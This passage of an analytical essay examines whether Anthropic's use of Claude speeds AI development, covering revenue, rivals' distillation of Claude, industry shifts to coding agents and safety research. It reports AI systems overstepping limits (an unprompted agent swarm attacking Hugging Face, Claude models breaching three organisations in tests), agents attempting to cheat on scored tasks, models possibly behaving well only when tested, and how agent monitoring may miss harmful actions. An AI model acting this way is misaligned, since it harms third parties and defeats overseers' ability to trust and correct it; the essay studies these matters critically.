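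Most of Anthropic's revenue growth may therefore have gone into sustaining the old pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so if revenue contributed to the recent acceleration, it must have done so another way, for instance by funding more experiments or more agents working on research.

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still get most of their money from investors rather than from revenue, and that investors provide it based on what they expect the companies to earn. Rising sales matter largely because they make those expectations credible. A report that AI has doubled the pace of research could have the same effect, so Anthropic may be able to raise money because of the research loop before it has produced any revenue. Its sale of shares to the public will give it an unusually good opportunity to do so.

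Supply limits how much compute the money can buy. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose compute grows faster than that must be taking a larger share of the total, so the industry as a whole can't speed up this way unless chip production speeds up. Data centres also need power and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

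Customers pay for Claude because it helps them, and they would still pay if Anthropic's staff never used it. In-house use matters to this route mainly because it brings better products to market earlier. Suppose AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast since October 2025, the figure METR's estimates imply for a year later. Without that speed-up, the company would have been about three months behind by May 2026, with the models it actually had in February. Revenue grew fivefold in the five months to May. If that growth was steady and sales depended only on model quality, the May figure would have been about $17 billion instead of $47 billion.

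The true effect was probably smaller. METR thinks AI contributed less to the acceleration in late 2025 than it does now, and some customers would have signed up for the older models anyway, as word spread and their staff learned to use agents. On the other hand, a delay could have cost Anthropic more if customers had gone to a competitor. But even without Claude's help in building the product, revenue of $17 billion would have been nearly twice December's.

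## Does Anthropic's coding lead speed up its rivals?

Anthropic's lead in coding agents has probably made some rivals develop AI faster, but nobody has measured by how much. Chinese developers appear to have trained models on Claude's answers, and leaders at OpenAI and Google cited Anthropic when they shifted effort to coding. Both companies were already working on coding agents, so Anthropic may only have led them to prioritize that work sooner.

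Nearly all the evidence on whether rivals have sped up is indirect, such as how many requests a company sent to Claude or what its managers told their staff. It also concerns the Claude that Anthropic sells, not the company's in-house use. That in-house use affects rivals mainly by helping Anthropic release better models sooner, which rivals can then use, copy or try to beat.

### When rivals' engineers use Claude

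A rival benefits most directly if it uses Claude to build its own models. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Anthropic's terms restrict customers from training competing systems without permission, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code to test GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI described its use of Claude as "industry standard". According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

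The companies were describing two different activities, comparing models and writing code with Claude. A comparison shows a developer where its model is weak, but it doesn't produce any of the developer's software. If OpenAI's engineers also wrote code with Claude, they got the same kind of help as Anthropic's own staff. The public statements don't show how much code they wrote this way.

The benefit to OpenAI was probably small in either case. Claude Code had been out for only about five months, and in METR's trial from the same period, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. OpenAI also had its own coding agent, and it released GPT-5 the week after the cut-off became public.

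Anthropic has since made a more serious claim about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal training infrastructure and for research on model architecture and on practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. All of this is AI R&D, and Alibaba would have had much better versions of Claude than OpenAI's engineers had in 2025. But only Anthropic has reported this, and it gave no estimate of how much time Claude saved.

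Even heavy use of Claude may give a rival little advantage over using the next best agent. Suppose a rival's researchers are twice as productive with Claude and 1.8 times as productive with another company's agent. Under Ryan Greenblatt's central assumptions about staff, compute and training runs, the rival's AI progress would be 1.31 times as fast with Claude and 1.25 times as fast with the other agent. Using Claude instead of the other agent would speed up the rival's progress by less than 5%.

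Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so it can't end a contract there as it did with OpenAI, and it closes accounts instead. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes resellers that spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

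Anthropic can also limit the model itself, as it did with Claude Fable 5. Such a limit applies even to a rival using a false name, but it also hampers independent researchers such as Kirgis and colleagues.

### Training on Claude's answers

The allegations against Chinese companies mostly concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends Claude a difficult programming problem, saves the answer and trains its own model to produce similar text. The developer doesn't have to pay experts to write solutions or use its own compute to search for them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracted developers short of compute because they could get repeated use out of one expensive query.

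Training a model on Claude's reasoning can be more useful than training it on Claude's final answers, because the model can learn from the intermediate steps how to reach an answer. A developer can also have Claude grade another model's answers and use the grades as rewards in further training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude's grades this way.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors doing this to Claude covertly and against its terms. The table lists the main campaigns Anthropic has alleged.

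| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
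| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, which Reuters saw, according to The Standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. The figures for May to July come from a threat report Anthropic published in September, which named seven Chinese developers.

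The two Alibaba rows overlap. The letter's total averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate held through May and early June, that leaves roughly 128 million exchanges for the following eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day. The public numbers don't show whether the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the senators or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

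Not every exchange is useful for training, and developers discard poor or repetitive answers. Some of the traffic also came from the developers' own customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to people who were trying to run its models inside tools such as Claude Code. Forwarding requests would give a developer real programming tasks along with Claude's solutions, but it would also let the developer serve customers with a better model than its own, so training might not have been the only motive.

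Anthropic's account of MiniMax links its own progress most directly to a rival's. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to collect training data from Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. If this is accurate, an improvement at Anthropic began to enter a competitor's training data within a day.

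A follower that copies this quickly could gain the leader's pace of improvement as well as its abilities. Suppose Anthropic's models gain 10 points a year on a capability index and a follower stays five months behind. If Anthropic's pace doubles to 20 points and the follower still trails by five months, the follower's pace has doubled too, even though the gap has grown from about 4 points to about 8. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* puts the delay before Chinese developers match a new American model at roughly four to six months. A stable delay would be consistent with followers inheriting the leader's pace, but it wouldn't show that distillation was the reason.

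Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking. *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his AI staff that distillation essentially replicates what Claude can already do and would make Claude difficult to surpass.

### How much of this have outsiders checked?

Anthropic bases its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, patterns in the accounts and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Outsiders haven't seen the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and supports American limits on selling them advanced chips.

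China's commerce ministry has said that claims of industrial-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Alibaba didn't answer requests for comment about the June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the industry researcher Tian Feng, who calls the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article appeared. He is right that distillation is common in the industry, but that doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

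Reuters conducted the most extensive outside check, reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material. The review confirms the practice in general, but the examples Reuters describes involve OpenAI's models, so they don't verify Anthropic's numbers.

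Independent evidence about Claude is more limited. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. The White House then accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Greenblatt's statistical analysis found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a considerable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But such text is also common on the public internet, and the analysis can't show how much K3 gained from it.

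Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot hadn't commented when The News International published *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's own report, gives little clear support to the White House's claim about Fable. It reports that only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Infobae describes an attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable, while Moonshot sent most of the forwarded requests to Opus. If the one case is Zhipu's, the White House must be relying on other evidence. The White House also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, and better chips could explain part of K3's quality without help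 from Claude.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Zhang reportedly barred ByteDance's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If ByteDance fell behind companies with similar staff and chips, the gap would roughly indicate how much distillation helps. But few Chinese companies have comparable resources, and those that do differ from ByteDance in many other ways.

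Without Claude, the accused companies could have copied another model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic's contribution to the accused companies' progress is therefore only how much more they could learn from Claude than from the next best model they could reach. That difference is probably largest in coding, where Claude has been strongest.

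### OpenAI and Google turn to coding

OpenAI and Google also changed their plans when Anthropic's coding tools succeeded. In April 2025, OpenAI released Codex CLI, which, like Claude Code, is a coding agent that works in a terminal. Google released Gemini CLI in June. The order of the releases is weak evidence that Anthropic prompted them, because OpenAI's tool came out less than two months after Claude Code and OpenAI had probably begun work on it before Claude Code was released.

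Statements from inside the companies are better evidence. In early 2026 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company would focus on coding and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". According to The Decoder, the Journal named Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger for the change.

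Soon after Simo's speech, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, as Palazzolo reported in The Information. The aim was to free compute for training and running other models, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. The speech alone would be weak evidence, because managers often invoke a competitor to create urgency, but OpenAI's willingness to give up a well-known product suggests that it meant what Simo said. How much of the freed compute went to coding isn't public.

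This case has a traceable link to Anthropic's in-house use of Claude. The Decoder attributes Anthropic's rise largely to Claude Code and Cowork, a version of the agent for people who don't program. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). If the work would otherwise have taken two months, Claude let Anthropic release Cowork, one of the products that alarmed OpenAI, several weeks sooner. Claude Code was already popular, though, so OpenAI would probably have reacted anyway.

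Google DeepMind formed a team to improve its coding models after its researchers concluded that Anthropic's tools were better. Keegan, in *Google DeepMind builds “strike team” to catch up to Anthropic models*, describes the goal as an AI system that can improve itself. Google co-founder Sergey Brin took part directly, and told staff in a memo quoted by The Decoder that Google had to catch up quickly in agents and have its models do most of the programming. Google was also putting more emphasis on models that write code for internal use, which it has to train on its own code, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*.

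All these accounts of Google come from one report in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources and the memo. Based on them, Anthropic's lead probably pushed Google to put more effort into automating its own engineering. They don't include how many people or chips Google moved, or what those would otherwise have worked on. Moving researchers to coding can also slow other work, so a company may not get faster overall unless better coding agents later make up for the lost progress.

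### Publishing results and hiding methods

Rivals also learn from what Anthropic publishes. When Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code, other companies learn that heavy use of agents is feasible, and their managers can be measured against that number. I know of no rival that has attributed a decision to one of these figures, and the reported remarks by Simo and Brin are about Anthropic's products.

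 The figures may therefore add to the pressure on rivals, but nothing shows that they caused it.

Anthropic worries that revealing its methods could help rivals, which was one of McCandlish's reasons for the redactions in METR's report, according to ETV Bharat. That worry is plausible for specific training improvements, which competitors can't easily observe from outside.

General working practices are much harder to keep secret. Anyone outside the restricted regions can buy Claude Code, and Anthropic publishes guides on how the agent works and how to organise long tasks. Employees who change jobs take their experience with them. According to Nolan, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote in January 2026 that AI produced 100% of his code. That was months before Anthropic published its eightfold figure, so at least some OpenAI staff had changed how they worked without needing that figure.

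Withholding methods therefore probably delays rivals on particular techniques but doesn't stop them from automating their own research. The redactions also didn't remove METR's finding of a doubled pace, which could lead a rival's managers to invest more in coding agents even if they don't know how Anthropic did it.

### Signs of the same loop at other companies

Several rivals now publish figures that resemble Anthropic's. The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank the companies by them.

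| Company | Share of code written by AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Over 25% in October 2024, later 50%, then 75% | New code across the company |
| Microsoft | About 30% in April 2025 | Code at the company, according to its chief executive |
| OpenAI | 100% in January 2026 | One researcher's own code |
| Anthropic | 70–90% in January 2026 | Code across the company, according to a spokesperson |
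| Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |

Google's figures cover a company that also runs a search engine, maps and an advertising business, so most of the code is unrelated to building AI models. The share of Google's code written by AI could rise from 50% to 75% without any change in the work of its AI researchers. The companies may also count different kinds of help. One programmer might accept AI suggestions for three quarters of what she types while still directing every line, and another might hand three quarters of his tasks to an agent and read the results. Both could report that AI wrote 75% of their code, though the second has probably saved far more time.

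In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with the 26% of AI R&D that Claude leads at Anthropic, or with Claude's 76% success rate on open-ended tasks. The 26% is a share of Anthropic's work, and it includes tasks in which people correct the agent. The 76% is the share of all attempts that needed no correction, whereas OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks.

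Suppose a company gives its agent 100 long tasks and 60 succeed, 33 of them after a person steps in. The company could report a 60% success rate, or that people intervened in 55% of successes. Anthropic's method would count only the 27 tasks that succeeded without correction. Ranking the company against Anthropic would require giving both agents the same tasks and using the same definitions of success and intervention.

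The figures suggest that OpenAI and Google have feedback loops of their own, as does OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in the share of research compute running coding agents and similar tools. None of these numbers measures acceleration, and METR has not published an assessment of any rival comparable to its assessment of Anthropic. If the rivals' own agents are now nearly as useful as Claude, losing access to Claude would not hurt them much, and Anthropic would influence them mainly through competition.

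### Would rivals have done it anyway?

There is good evidence that rivals didn't need Anthropic to give them the idea. The start-up Cognition presented Devin, an agent meant to complete whole software projects, in March 2024, almost a year before Claude Code. In October 2024, Google reported that AI wrote over a quarter of its new code. In October 2025, some months before Simo called Anthropic's success a wake-up call, OpenAI announced its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Every large AI company also had an obvious commercial reason to build coding tools, since programmers pay well for them.

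This makes it very unlikely that OpenAI and Google would have ignored coding agents without Anthropic. But closing a popular product to free up compute for a coding project takes much more commitment than just having the project. Google had strong reasons to build the best coding tools, yet its own researchers still thought in 2026 that Anthropic's were better. Simo's and Brin's interventions suggest that both companies would have moved more slowly without pressure from Anthropic.

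Anthropic's example therefore probably leads rivals to reorganise sooner than they otherwise would, and the effect may be modest. Suppose a rival reorganised in March because of Anthropic and would otherwise have done so in September. If the change makes its AI progress 20% faster, it gains 1.2 months' worth of progress in those six months. After September it progresses at the same pace as it would have anyway, but its models stay 1.2 months further along. That gain would grow somewhat if the better models helped with the rival's research. It would be smaller if the reorganisation took several months to have any effect.

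The objection is weaker for distillation. A company can decide to build a coding agent without Anthropic's example, but it can't train on Claude's answers unless Claude exists. It could train on another company's model instead, so the benefit of using Claude depends on how much better Claude is at the same tasks. If Anthropic's allegations are accurate, Chinese developers have probably gained more than a head start, since they got training data that they would have had to spend more to produce themselves.

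Internal records would help most to separate Anthropic's influence from what rivals had already planned. A 2025 budget that already assigned Sora's compute to coding would support the objection, while a sudden transfer after Anthropic's sales rose, with no earlier plan to make one, would weaken it. OpenAI is preparing to go public, and its filings might show how its research spending changed, though probably not by project.

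Outsiders could instead compare how quickly rivals' models improved in different areas. If Anthropic's success led rivals to focus more on coding, their coding scores should have started rising faster after the reorganisations of 2026, while their scores in areas such as video or general knowledge should not have. If all the scores started rising faster together, a common cause such as better training methods or more chips would be more likely. The test would work poorly if coding agents quickly improved research in every area, because a successful reorganisation would then also raise all the scores.

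A developer could measure how much distillation helps by training two copies of the same model, one on Claude's answers and one on answers from other sources, and comparing them. The accused companies may well have done this, but they have no reason to publish the results. Anthropic's account closures offer a rougher test. If the closures really cut a company off, and its next models improved more slowly than those of competitors that kept their access, Claude had probably been helping. This test would require Anthropic to publish when it closed the accounts and how much traffic came back through new ones.

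## Does safety work gain enough to justify the speed-up?

Claude has made some safety research much faster and cheaper. Outsiders can't tell whether safety work as a whole is keeping up with Anthropic's models, but there are reasons to doubt it. The gains are clearest on problems that a computer can score, and many of the hardest safety problems can't be scored this way. Anthropic argues that it should stay at the frontier because others would build powerful AI without it. This is a reasonable argument against Anthropic stopping on its own, but it gives much less support to using Claude to develop new models as fast as possible.

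### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. Several companies and governments can build powerful AI, and some will do so whatever Anthropic does.
2. How dangerous the result is depends on how carefully they build it.
3. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, find ways to make them safe and lead other companies to adopt those methods.
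4. If that company stopped alone, another would take the lead and the danger would remain.
5. A careful company should therefore stay at the frontier for as long as it believes it can build AI safely.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, traces this reasoning to Anthropic's founding. He calls the third step a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In a public example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise, as the blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

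Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leading company has the most influence on its competitors, but it also gives them more reason to hurry.

The fourth step appears in Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, which argues that one company could pause at once, but this would only change who leads. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Checking on them would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that cheated could take the lead. Semafor reported the essay as a call for a global slowdown, although Anthropic had asked only for the option to slow down.

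In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did call for a slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.)

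Amodei also says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

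If a year is worth that much, the speed-up has had a large downside. If the pace of progress doubled, as METR estimates, Anthropic gained an extra year of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, probably mostly by using AI in its own research.

### How fast safety work has to go

Suppose AI is 24 months away from some dangerous ability, which gives safety researchers time for 24 months' worth of work at their current pace. If AI research becomes twice as fast, only 12 months remain, and safety research must also become twice as fast to get the same work done. If safety research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, researchers will complete 18 months' worth, but if it becomes three times as fast, they will complete 36 and be better prepared than they would have been without the speed-up.

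Some precautions don't get faster when research does. If the speed-up means a dangerous ability arrives in 12 months instead of 24, a law that takes 18 months to pass would come six months after the ability instead of six months before it.

Chan and colleagues say existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic has published one relevant set of figures, in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. In one week of July 2026, safety work accounted for about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and about 12% of the AI-driven work.

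Anthropic calls its count conservative, so safety's true share may be higher. The share depends heavily on what the company counts as safety work. Teaching a model to admit when it doesn't know something, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. A single week can also be misleading, because one large experiment elsewhere in the company would reduce safety's share.

Even an accurate figure for safety's share of compute is a poor measure of effort, since many safety studies need few chips. How that share changes over time would be more informative. Suppose it had fallen from 10% to 6% during a year in which total R&D compute tripled. Safety researchers would have 1.8 times as many chips, but everyone else would have 3.1 times as many, so safety work would have grown but fallen behind other work. Anthropic hasn't published figures for other weeks, so outsiders don't know whether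 anything like this has happened.

Better models can also help with safety directly. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. But Anthropic notes that fixing them is now the bottleneck. Until a vulnerability is fixed, an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

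### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The best evidence that Claude speeds up safety research is an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents tried to train small, openly available models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules).

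Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result for the other agents and tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined these fractions, c₁ to cₙ, with a geometric mean:

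overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. Because the agents were scored by geometric mean, they couldn't do well by fixing one symptom and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and they did not let the agents train a model on Claude's answers, because that would have copied Claude's behaviour without finding a new method.

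The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The top-ranked methods also improved the models' scores on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that one agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

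Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the human researchers. The agents saw their scores and kept improving their methods, while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat.

A chart in Anthropic's summary makes the difference look even larger. For deception, it shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The summary reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. If that comparison uses the same scale as the chart, the best human proposal closed roughly 65% to 70% of the gap, and the person who wrote it had only one attempt.

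Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results in this study, but agents in the earlier weak-to-strong project made much less progress without one. The newer agents ran on a better model and began with a survey of published methods, and either could explain the difference.

Anthropic also tried the approach on a large model. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 methods on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This test is particularly relevant to the feedback loop because developers may one day have to rely on models they already trust to align stronger ones.

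The study's main limitation is that it covers only known failures that already have benchmarks. Anthropic says some failures may be too rare or too new to have one. The study also didn't test whether the improvements last when a model is then trained extensively on other tasks. An automated monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

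A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test, in which case better benchmark scores would not prove that anyone had fixed the model. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems like this, where people's judgement is unreliable and errors go unnoticed.

Claude therefore speeds up safety work most when that work resembles ordinary model training, where an agent can raise a score through many attempts. Safety research has fewer such scores than capabilities research, so it will probably gain less from the same agents unless researchers find ways to measure its harder problems.

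### Can people still supervise the agents?

Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that the company analysed for August 2026, or more than 20,000 decisions. About 50 cases a week went to people for review. If those cases came from the blocked decisions, people reviewed roughly one in a hundred of them.

The low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the monitor misses a lot. If all of the roughly 21,000 blocks were justified, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions would have missed about 200, while one that catches half would have missed about 21,000. The published rate would be the same in both cases. Anthropic could estimate how many harmful actions the monitor misses by planting known ones in the agents' work and reporting how many it catches.

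Some harmful actions have got past Anthropic's safeguards. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the company later walked the letter back. In his September essay, Amodei attributed such incidents partly to imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. He also wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*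 (2026).

Supervision also depends on the supervisors' skills. Programmers learn to notice subtle flaws largely by writing and repairing code, and Anthropic's staff now do little of either by hand. In the company's 2025 study, staff worried that using Claude could weaken the skills they need to check its work, a problem the study called the "paradox of supervision". Some respondents deliberately practised without Claude.

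Nobody has measured how far those skills have declined. In Anthropic's June essay, one employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's impression, but the problem is likely to get worse as the company hires people who have never done the work without agents, because they may never acquire the skills that experienced engineers could gradually lose.

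Better tools could make up for some of this. Claude already reviews code and monitors other agents. But using Claude to supervise Claude works only if the two don't make the same mistakes. The essay warns that under full automation, rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

### What critics charge, and how Anthropic replies

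Some of Anthropic's critics agree with the company about the danger. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae argues that Amodei's essay, published soon afterwards, makes the same diagnosis but proposes a different response. Of the three steps in Amodei's plan, Anthropic committed itself only to the first, letting in outside evaluators. The second, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, would need an exemption from American competition law, and the third would need talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic had not promised in September to slow down by itself, but in November it did announce some limits of its own.

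Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policies, makes a more damaging charge when he lists version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy among actions that conflict with the company's stated mission. That version, in force since February 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

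A company loses the most by pausing when competitors are close behind, so the change removed the promise in the cases where it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic's general answer is that pausing alone achieves little. But it also had competitors when it made the promise, so if this answer is right, either the original commitment was a mistake or the company had expected others to follow.

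The new policy relies more on disclosure, including regular Risk Reports. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these at first, but after reading the August report he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was revealing alarming information it didn't have to publish. Disclosure lets outsiders object but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

Calvin's list also includes deals for $500 billion of compute, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy use of compute for AI R&D and the growing share of that R&D that Claude leads. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answered with a detailed list of costly decisions: delaying the release of Claude Mythos, filtering aggressively for biological misuse, supporting limits on chip exports and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the cost was substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several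 of these decisions.

Amodei's examples show that the company will give up revenue for safety. But most of them are restrictions on who can use its models, which do little to slow the development of new ones. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff were already using Mythos when the public did not yet have access. The delay protected outsiders from misuse, but the feedback loop inside the company continued.

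After a White House agreement on AI safety, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei undermines this claim in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If so, the argument for influence supports staying close to the frontier, and Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of that influence.

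Mowshowitz objects more broadly, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic leads competitors to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as he believes, the harm outweighs the benefit. He adds that Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that AI can't be built safely, but doesn't explain how he would find out. Amodei responds to this kind of criticism by saying that the company has made many mistakes but its record validates the strategy. That record can't show how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic.

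### How much the November measures slow down

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced the measures with his second essay. Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

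The 14-day waiting period directly favours safety. Safety, security and alignment researchers may use the new model during that time, so they have a better tool than their colleagues in capabilities research.

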